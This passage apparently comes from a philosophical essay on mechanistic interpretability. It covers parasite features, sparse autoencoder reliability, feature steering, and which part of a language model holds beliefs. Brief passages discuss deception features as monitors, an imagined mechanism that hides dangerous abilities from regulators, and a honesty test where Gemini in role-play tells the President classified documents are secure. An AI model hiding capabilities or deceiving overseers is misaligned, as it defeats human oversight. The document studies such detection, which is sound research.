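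David Chalmers answered in 1996 that an object implements a computation only if it would also have gone through the right states in circumstances that never arose. If somebody had set the traffic light to amber at noon, it would have turned red next. Nothing about the stone determines what setting it to "amber" would have involved, or guarantees that "red" would have followed. Chalmers saw that this requirement was too weak. An object with a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton without inputs, because each combination of time and dial setting is a distinct state that we can label. He therefore added that a complex computation's states must have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object.

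Interchange interventions already test what a network would do in other circumstances, so requiring a match to hold counterfactually cannot by itself exclude the maps that Sutter and colleagues found. Each input produces distinctive activations, which allow the same kind of mapping as the clock and the dial. Even Chalmers's requirement of separate parts is weaker here, because an alignment map can define "parts" by redescribing a whole layer.

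The problem also resembles the objection to Davies's test that some mechanism might correct ten separate memory cells together for the wrong reason. An alignment map can produce similarly coordinated changes, but the map is supplied by the researcher and isn't part of the network. Millikan would choose among mappings by asking how a system uses its states, but researchers are still trying to find that out for a network.

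### Linear maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as in the example with s and c. Units usually combine the activations they receive by multiplying and adding, so a value that a linear map can extract is also easy for the next layer to use. A linear map also has much less capacity to store a hidden list of answers. When Sutter and colleagues tested the name-order account on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, whereas the most complicated maps succeeded from the start.

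But their results don't fully justify the restriction. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so an account could be correct even if no linear map fits it. If researchers use linear maps only because they are easy to train and understand, that choice isn't evidence about the network.

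Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberately absurd account, in which a language model chooses "is" when the subject is a man and "are" when the subject is a woman. Real models choose the verb according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Yet the researchers trained a linear map that made Pythia-1B behave under intervention as if it followed the absurd rule.

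A simplified version of their explanation uses two units. Unit n controls the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. Unit g records gender, but nothing later in the network depends on it. For one man, n and g are both −1. For one woman, n is still −1 but g is 1, so both sentences get "is". Now suppose we map the two units to g and v = n − 2g. In the man's sentence, v is 1. If we copy g = 1 from the woman's sentence and keep v at 1, converting back gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, and the network produces "are". The map has made the verb depend on gender, although it doesn't in the original network.

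Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output. They proved that a linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

The gender account is implausible, especially since the model chooses "is" for both sentences without intervention. The second example is more worrying because its account is plausible. On this account, Llama 3.1 8B records whether to carry a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 does not. If the account is right, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations did not produce such changes reliably, but slightly more flexible linear maps did.

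The researchers then found evidence that this feature was a parasite too. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In a genuine case, where the model matched verbs to singular and plural subjects, one direction could both separate the cases and change the answer. When the researchers removed the two carrying directions from Llama, its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which would make no sense if the model were using it to carry.

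*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes inserting a component, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce some behaviour, from removing it, which tests whether it is necessary. The supposed carry feature did well on the first test and badly on the second. The second result is strong evidence against it, though not proof, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for what researchers remove. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally that the effect of an intervention may come from the procedure itself.

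### New inputs and untrained networks

A map that works like a list of answers should fail on inputs that are not on the list. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 by training a map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, although maps had done well on new sentences whose names could have appeared in training. An account about the order of names should apply to any names. Success on new inputs is therefore useful evidence about the network if the inputs are new in a way that should not matter to the account.

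But parasite features can pass this test, because both of their directions exist in the network and keep their roles in new sentences. The maps in *Parasite Features* succeeded on examples kept out of training.

Another safeguard is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. If the account fits equally well before training, the match is not evidence of anything the network has learned. This comparison would have shown that the perfect scores on the name task were not evidence of learning. It may work less well against parasites. An untrained language model presumably has no direction that reliably controls whether verbs are singular or plural, so the absurd account of gender would probably fit the trained model better, and the comparison would seem to support it.

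Researchers can reduce this risk by also testing accounts they know are false. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar when they fitted a helix to numbers in random order and found that the helix had no effect. If the same kind of map makes both a plausible account and an absurd one fit, the plausible one gains little support. A control like this can show that a method is too permissive, but an account that passes may still be wrong.

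### What makes one explanation better?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, look for further criteria in the philosophy of science. They describe two groups whose explanations of the same network both appeared valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a set of explanatory virtues, qualities they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

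Simplicity is one virtue of an explanation, but two explanations can rank differently depending on how we measure it. We can count the things an explanation mentions, or measure the length of its description or of the shortest program that could generate it. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not pick out a single account, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation because it involves one extra unit.

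Unless we have reason to think that training favoured a simple mechanism in a particular network, preferring the simpler account of it may only reflect what we find easy to understand. Training sometimes does favour simple mechanisms, as when the network that added modulo 113 replaced its memorised answers with a general method. But the second skull network was disorganised inside, and some language models seem to do arithmetic with many separate rules.

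There is a better reason to prefer simple maps. A complicated map can do the work that the account attributes to the network, so we should count it as part of the explanation. The physicist David Deutsch argued that good explanations are "hard to vary", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn his idea into a formula that suggests one way to do this. In their version, an explanation E has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

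log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how well E fits the data and k(E) is its complexity. If E includes the map, a map containing a long list of answers lowers the score. Millhouse's test excludes chess moves in a cloud of gas for a similar reason. However, the map that connected carrying with a change of ten was fairly simple, so counting its complexity would not be enough to exclude it.

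Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more demanding standard. They distinguish an explanation that only gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. They define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own. Nanda and colleagues met part of this standard when they predicted the cosines and sines inside their network as well as its answers. To defend the carry account of Llama, researchers would have to trace how information about carrying reaches the tens digit when they don't intervene. The evidence from *Parasite Features* suggests that this information does not reach the tens digit along the directions found by the map.

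This standard still leaves choices to the researcher, including how close a match has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a good explanation depends partly on the concepts and purposes of the people who use it. Someone who wants a rough warning that a network is about to make a mistake can ignore details that matter to someone who wants a guarantee. These purposes affect how much detail each person needs, but not whether Llama carries a 1.

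## Is an interpretable feature a concept the model uses?

Researchers who study language models often make much broader claims than whether Llama carries a 1. They might report, for example, that a model has a "deception feature", because some direction in its activations is strongly active when a text describes lies and tricks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes the property that this part responds to. The word itself therefore blurs the difference between vehicle and content. The label "deception feature" can suggest at least four claims:

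| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about deception | A probe or feature separates deceptive texts from honest ones, including new kinds of text |
| The network uses this information | Removing it changes the model's answers as expected, while other information stays the same |
| The state's function is to stand for deception | Its usefulness for tracking deception explains why training produced it, and it can be wrong about a text |
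| The model has the concept of deception | The model recognises deception in unfamiliar cases, draws the right conclusions from it and combines it with other ideas |

A state can carry information about deception that the network never uses. The network can also use a state that carries this information but has a different function, such as recognising crime novels. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept that a model has the concept of deception without accepting that any one state stands for it.

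### Harding's tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform a task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding takes these criteria from existing philosophical theories and regards them as building blocks, not a complete definition.

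Researchers can test for information with a probe. Suppose half the sentences in a test have a singular subject and half a plural one, so that we need one bit to say which kind a sentence is. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. In general,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations h, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and L is the probe's average loss.

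Carrying information about something is an easy test to pass. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, nothing in particular would prevent language models from representing the world. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the presence of information and its use as separate claims.

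To test for use, Harding would remove the information and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If it relies on information about grammatical number, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model switches to "was", the researchers have probably disturbed something else. They should check that probes for other properties still give the same readings. Nobody can check every property, so Harding treats this test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

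Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected mistake. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

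*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, and also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a particular task. But the possibility of error matters for a label like "deception feature". Suppose the feature becomes active when the model reads a charming but honest sales pitch. This is an error if the feature represents deception, but not if it represents smooth talk. If we can't say what would count as an error, we have no good reason to prefer one label to the other.

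Harding limits her criteria to subpersonal representations, so a state could meet all of them without the model having the concept. Deceiving someone also requires more than having the concept of deception. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, and lying as stating something one doesn't believe. A model that follows a novel about a swindler may need to represent deception even though it isn't deceiving anyone.

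Research on truth in language models has faced a similar problem. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. According to Williams and colleagues, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often relied on cues that correlated with truth only in the training examples. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and found that they could make models treat false statements as true by changing activations along the directions their probes had found. This is evidence that models use the information, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets further conditions for calling such a state a belief. Like Harding, it requires accuracy and use, but it also requires coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart for a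 property like grammatical number.

### Why features might be concepts

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features do one of the main jobs of concepts, which is to connect different appearances of the same thing. A language model's training text describes the same people, places and objects in many phrasings and languages. Treating these descriptions alike improves next-word prediction, so training favors a single state that responds to all of them. One feature they describe responds to the word for eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws an eye. Another, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A model that only matched strings of letters would be unlikely to group these together.

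Their argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent such properties as directions in their activations. This is plausible partly because, as with linear maps, the next layer can easily read a direction. It also lets a network represent several properties at once. A description of the Matterhorn might produce high values along directions for tallness, symmetry and mountain peaks. If the hypothesis is correct, the activations x in a layer are approximately a sum,

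x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where each f is a direction and each a is the strength of that feature. For most texts, nearly all of these strengths are zero.

A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles, but a language model needs many more features. Researchers think it fits them in by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement they call superposition. If two directions are 85 degrees apart, a feature with a strength of 1 also produces a value of about 0.09 along the other direction. The network can filter out such small values as long as few features are active together, which is usually the case. For example, a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom discusses quantum physics.

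The number of directions that fit into a space, with every pair within a given tolerance of a right angle, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz quote an estimate that 100,000 directions would fit into 100 dimensions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees. That estimate is too high, because with so many directions at least one pair must be more than 5 degrees from a right angle.

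Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover these directions. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …),

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, each z is the strength it gives to one of its own features, and λ determines how heavily to penalise active features. The method assumes that the cheapest accurate reconstruction will use the same features as the network.

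### Does a network have one list of features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show how that assumption can fail in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles, a small autoencoder can describe a blue square with two features, each with a strength of 1, and incur a penalty of 2λ. A larger autoencoder can have a single feature for blue squares, which needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the same activations, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours nine features, one for each coloured shape, even though the network has only six.

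Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find canonical units, features that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on the language model GPT-2, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Many of the added features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so its original set of features was incomplete. One of these added features responded to the phrase "make sure" and resembled nothing in the smallest autoencoder.

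They also tested whether large autoencoders find indivisible features, by training a second autoencoder to build 49,152 feature directions out of 2,304 simpler ones. It used about four simpler directions for each feature. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. But the simpler directions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions, so the Einstein feature may contain more than these parts.

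A feature doesn't have to be indivisible to work like a concept. People can think about Einstein without thinking about each thing they know about him, and a network might likewise use a composite state as a unit. Williams and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect one correct way to divide up a network, since biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules. This is a good explanation when two autoencoders differ in how much detail they give, but two of the same size can also divide up a network differently.

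Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

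Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer words. The disagreement depends partly on the method. Older types of autoencoder gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features. A feature that recurs across training runs is more likely to reflect something about the network than one that appears only once, but researchers still need to test whether the network uses it.

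Even a stable feature can have a misleading label. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a problem called feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". It can reduce its penalty by including the information about the letter L in the lion feature and leaving the general feature inactive whenever "lion" appears. Someone looking at the general feature's strongest examples would see only words beginning with L and might never notice the exception. Similarly, a deception feature could stay inactive during a particular kind of fraud because the autoencoder has a separate feature for that kind.

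Some properties may not correspond to single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a group of autoencoder features for weekdays in GPT-2 formed a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday and Sunday then both have a value of about 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, so this direction can't show which of them comes after Monday. An autoencoder might list seven separate weekday features without showing their order. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different training runs may divide such a shape differently, which could explain some of their results. As with Llama's circle of months, the shape alone doesn't show how the network uses the days.

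### Clean features in a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which words in new examples would activate the feature. In many cases, particularly with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

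They also tested a control in which every occurrence of a word received a fresh random code, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the other random networks, a word always had the same code, and the random layers evidently preserved enough of it for an autoencoder to find. Features in these networks therefore carry information about words, but nothing in them has learned to use it.

Heap and colleagues did find one important difference. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, whereas features in the random networks mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. We would expect this if training produces more abstract features. They also report that autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in chess models with random weights. They suggest that language differs from chess because a word like "serendipitous"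 is already rare and meaningful before any network processes it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language, the autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best type recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. When all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent.

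In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B but forced each feature to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests. Descriptions of their features scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of whether researchers can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

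These directions were less random than they sound. Gemma's activations in this layer have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.02. A direction that stays within 37 degrees of its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with some quite different direction that training favours. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and in another type of autoencoder the explained variation fell from 85 to 58 per cent. Learning the directions therefore does matter, but random directions still score high enough that a good score isn't strong evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the tests are inadequate, not that autoencoders are useless. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports redundancy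 among features and hidden cases in which one feature has several meanings.

Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, a newer type of network that learns to imitate what part of a model computes rather than only reproduce its activations. Lindsey and colleagues used a method of this kind to find the feature for adding 6 and 9 in Claude. Replacing that feature changed Claude's answer in the way its label implied, which is stronger evidence for the feature than a clear description.

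### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in a language model responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found it in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and Beckmann and Queloz use it as their main example.

There is good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature carries information about the bridge. It responded to many descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and to pictures. Templeton and colleagues checked that it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present, although it also responded weakly to similar bridges and other places in San Francisco. To rule out absorption, researchers would also have to look for mentions of the bridge that don't activate the feature.

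Templeton and colleagues tested what the feature does by steering, which means intervening on a feature to change what a model writes. They fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says it has none, but the steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature has a causal effect on what the system does and that the system actively uses it.

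Steering shows that the feature can affect what Claude says, but it doesn't quite show that Claude normally uses it. Pushing the back of a car sideways can change its direction, but drivers don't steer with the back wheels. The tests of Llama's number circles also needed unusually strong changes. An autoencoder feature also involves two directions, one that it uses to detect something in the activations and one that it adds to the reconstruction. Text examples test the first direction, and steering tests the second. A mismatch between two such directions revealed the problem with the supposed carry feature in Llama.

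Harding's test would provide better evidence of use. Researchers could remove the information about the Golden Gate Bridge and ask Claude what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called. If Claude uses the information, it should answer less reliably, but it should still name the bridge between Manhattan and Brooklyn correctly. They could also replace the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge, at a normal strength, and see whether Claude's answers about location, colour and age all change to match.

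Beckmann and Queloz base the claim about function on the model's training history. Training strengthens whatever helps the model predict text. If the feature exists because it helped Claude predict texts about the bridge, then on a theory like Millikan's it has the function of representing the bridge, and it is a mistake for it to be active when the topic is Claude's physical form. The argument is reasonable, but the steering experiment does not show Claude making this mistake, because the researchers forced the feature to be active. A better example would be Claude saying "San Francisco" because a picture of the similar red bridge in Lisbon activated the feature. If turning the feature down corrected the answer, this example would pass Harding's test for misrepresentation.

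Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that a model learns to distinguish inputs only when this helps it to choose its next word. The feature's function might therefore be to make certain words more likely rather than to stand for a bridge. The steered answer counts somewhat against this, since Claude took on the role of the bridge and didn't just repeat its name. But words like "orange" and "towers" often occur in texts about the bridge, so one answer can't settle which function the feature has.

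The steering result is least informative about whether Claude has the concept. Anyone with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can recognise that they aren't the bridge, and Claude failed to do this when the feature was at its strongest. But the failure doesn't show that the unsteered model lacks the concept, since a person who has it might say something equally strange under hypnosis. We would learn more by asking ordinary questions. A model with the concept should be able to work out, for instance, what would happen to commuters if the bridge closed, or how the view would change if somebody painted it green.

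### Does a clean feature show that a model has the concept?

Dennett's view implies that finding an interpretable feature does not show that the model uses the corresponding concept. He would ask whether we can predict what the model does by assuming that it has the concept. An autoencoder can find a feature that is easy to label in a network with random weights, but assuming that the network has the concept does not help us predict its output. In a trained model, the feature may help explain how the model produces a pattern of behaviour, but our reason for ascribing the concept would be the pattern itself.

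Davies would be more interested in the feature, because he requires a shared cause for the inferences that belong to a concept. A thinker with the concept of deception can infer from "The seller deceived the buyer" that the buyer came to believe something false, and from "The spy deceived the guard" that the guard did too. A feature that is active for both sentences is a good candidate for the shared cause, but it might affect only the tone of the model's answer. Davies would want to know whether one change to the feature alters both inferences and others of the same form.

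Millikan would look at how training produced the feature and how later parts of the network use it. On her theory, a feature in a network with random weights has no function and so represents nothing, even if a probe can read it accurately. Beckmann and Queloz borrow her idea that concepts let us keep track of the same thing in different circumstances, but she also denied that using the same vehicle twice amounts to recognising the same thing. The bridge feature may be active whenever Claude reads about the bridge in English or Japanese, just as Zak greeted his doctor correctly every morning. To test for recognition, researchers could give the model an invented fact about the bridge in English and ask about it in Japanese without using the bridge's name. If the model answered correctly, they could test whether it relied on the feature to connect the two descriptions.

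### Does a missing feature show that a model lacks the concept?

A search that finds no deception feature may have missed it. Another training run could produce it, a larger autoencoder could include it, or the network could represent deception with several directions instead of one. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders tended to miss rare features, and deception may be rare in the training text. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should allow for several vehicles and formats of representation within one network. Researchers can also look for the wrong categories, as they first did with Othello-GPT.

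Even if somebody showed that a model had no single state for deception, the philosophers would still disagree about whether it had the concept. Dennett accepted that the chess program had a belief about its queen, and he would treat the model the same way. If it reliably recognised deception in new situations, predicted what the deceived person would do and explained how to expose the trick, he would say that it had the concept in the only sense that matters.

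Davies could accept that a model has a concept without a clean feature for it, because the shared cause of its inferences might involve many units or a complicated shape that no autoencoder would list. But if the model's inferences about the buyer and the guard shared no relevant cause inside the network, he would conclude that it only appeared to have the concept. Showing this would take much more evidence than an unsuccessful search for a feature, since researchers would have to show that changes affecting one inference generally left the others alone.

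Millikan would allow different vehicles for the same thing, as when people connect the sound of a bird with the sight of a treetop. A model might have one state for lies in conversation, another for forged documents and another for camouflage in animals, with no feature that covers them all. She would care most about whether the model can apply what it has learned about one of these to another when it needs to. If it can, something in the network must connect them, but that could be a process in later layers rather than a feature.

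These possibilities matter to anyone who wants to use a deception feature to monitor a model. Williams and colleagues describe three imaginary mechanisms that withhold information: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one protects home addresses, and one sends people with chest pain to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis. A monitor might flag all three, although only the first is a reason for alarm. It might also miss concealment that activates some other feature. Developers could estimate how often it misses concealment by getting the model to mislead people in many ways, in a setting where the developers know the truth, and counting the cases in which the feature stays inactive.

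## Who or what has the concepts in a language model?

When a person deceives someone, it is obvious who has the beliefs and intentions that deception requires. In the case of a language model, there are several candidates, and we may learn little about one from evidence about another.

### An agent that catches circles

The distinction between personal and subpersonal levels can apply to artificial agents too, as de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble argued in *Beyond persons* (2007). They use "personal" for any agent, rational or not. A personal-level explanation describes how the agent interacts with its surroundings, and a subpersonal one describes the machinery that makes the interaction possible.

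Their main example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. Circles and diamonds fall towards the agent, which moves sideways to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Beer used simulated evolution to produce a small neural network that could do this, then analysed mathematically how the network and its surroundings change together. His explanation did not mention internal representations, and he thought it raised doubts about whether theories of cognition need them.

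De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble accept that such an agent may have no internal representations, but argue that we still need to describe it as catching and avoiding things, because a description of the mechanism already relies on such terms. A complete record of the simulation would list the state of every unit and the position of every shape at every moment, but not which of these matter. Beer could pick out the relevant ones only because he had already described the agent as something that tells circles from diamonds. Any attempt to reduce that description to the mechanism would then be circular.

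Someone who wants to explain behavior only by mechanisms could replace "catching" with a measurement, such as the distance between the agent and the shape when the shape lands. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble could answer that nobody would choose this distance without an interest in catching. They would be right, but this shows only that agent-level terms help us decide what to explain. A chemist may study a mushroom because people who ate it fell ill, yet her account of how its poison blocks an enzyme need not mention illness.

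Their argument is stronger about content. On their view, a state inside the agent is about circles only because it helps the agent deal with circles, so a claim about the state depends on a claim about the agent. The claim about the agent may also need correcting. If Beer's agent turned out to catch ovals as well, we would have to say it catches rounded shapes, much as McDowell had to say that the frog sees moving specks.

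### Four things that might have a belief

Beer's agent has one body in one place, so we know which agent we are describing. This is less clear in an example that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take from an honesty test. The prompt casts a language model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were. At least four things might or might not believe that there was an incident:

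| Candidate | What it consists of | Does it believe there was an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The network | The weights that all its conversations share | No, because only this prompt mentions one |
| One conversation | The network together with the text so far | Possibly, or it may treat the prompt as fiction |
| The character | The guard whom the model portrays | Yes, within the story |
| A system with written memory | A network, files of notes and a program that connects them | Only if it stores a note about the incident and uses it later |

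*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) lists three things to which philosophers have assigned beliefs: the network, the conversation and the character. Each has something in its favor. The network is the source of whatever knowledge its conversations have in common, such as that Paris is in France, but it can take part in thousands of conversations at once and contradict itself between them. A single conversation has a more unified body of information, which can change when somebody presents new evidence. Considering the character often gives us the best predictions. To predict what the guard will tell the President next, we should consider what a guard would want to hide. But we can predict the lines of a character in a play in the same way, without thinking that the character exists.

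### A diary in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue for systems with written memory, which they call language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory. A program records the resident's observations in a file, as English sentences, and uses a language model to pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them and decide what the resident should do next. The program saves these plans in the file too. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan it.

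Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of belief and desire, this resident has both. Anyone who explains belief by dispositions to act, or takes the intentional stance, can point to the resident's behaviour. Fodor required inner states that have content, act as causes and largely fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find such states in the sentences in the file, and conclude of such agents that "their language of thought is English!" The sentences have content and affect what the resident does, and if we read that it wants to hold a party, we can predict that it will invite people.

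It would be easy to check that the sentences in the file cause the resident's behavior. If somebody changed the time of the party in the file, the resident should start inviting people for the new time. But if ten separate notes mentioned the time, all ten would need changing. In this respect, the file is more like Davies's speaker with the grid of memory cells than his speaker with a single rule.

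The sentences also do nothing until the language model reads them. To plan a party, the model has to know that parties need guests, which the file may not state. So only some of the resident's thoughts can be in English. If the file contains the sentence "It is cold and it is dark", the network still has to infer that it is cold. Whether all such inferences have a shared cause, as Davies required, depends on the network, not the file.

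Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer the charge of circularity with Attneave's point that a part may help to explain a whole if it is less capable than the whole. GPT-3.5, the model behind the residents, could not by itself remember yesterday or carry out a plan over several days. A resident can do both, so it may have lasting beliefs and desires that the network lacks, even if it gets its concepts from the network. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On his view, a resident without experiences would at best be a borderline believer.

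### Reading attitudes from activations

A language model on its own keeps no record like a Smallville resident's file, which anyone can read. In 2025 David Chalmers proposed that researchers try to construct such a record from a model's mechanisms and behaviour. He calls this propositional interpretability, after propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or hoping that something is the case. One of his goals is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A list of active features would not be enough, because features for Paris and for rain might both be active whether a model believed that it was raining in Paris, doubted it or had merely read a question about it.

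In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current methods of looking inside models are too fragile to identify attitudes. Researchers typically decide what a state must be like to count as a belief, then look for a pattern of activations that fits. But a probe for truth may instead track something that usually accompanies it, such as agreement with most experts. Researchers have also reported two directions in models' activations that are connected with truth. One separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other also depends on whether a statement contains a negation. Friedman and Duede think a mind with a truth direction it seldom used would be very different from ours.

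Their main objection relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose. A cook may believe that a mushroom is edible and eat it herself, but refuse to take this for granted when cooking for guests. Her evidence and belief are the same in both cases, but she accepts that the mushroom is edible only in the first. To tell a belief from an acceptance, we have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the agent does. A probe that labels statements as true or false could give the same reading for a belief and an acceptance.

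Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many settings and to use internal methods alongside it. Chalmers could agree to much of this, since his proposal also covers behaviour. A defender of probes could add that the problem is with the examples, not the probes. Researchers could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and check whether the probe's reading changes along with the model's decisions. Friedman and Duede say that designing such examples would take research, but this is no reason to think it can't be done. Behaviour can also mislead researchers, because a system that hides a belief may act as if it didn't have it.

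### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes in this way, but they looked only at what models wrote. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 questions, of which three asked in different ways how likely something was and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

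Many of the decisions were equivalent. Suppose that missing a case of kidney disease is r times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should then order a test whenever the probability of disease is above

t = 1/(r + 1).

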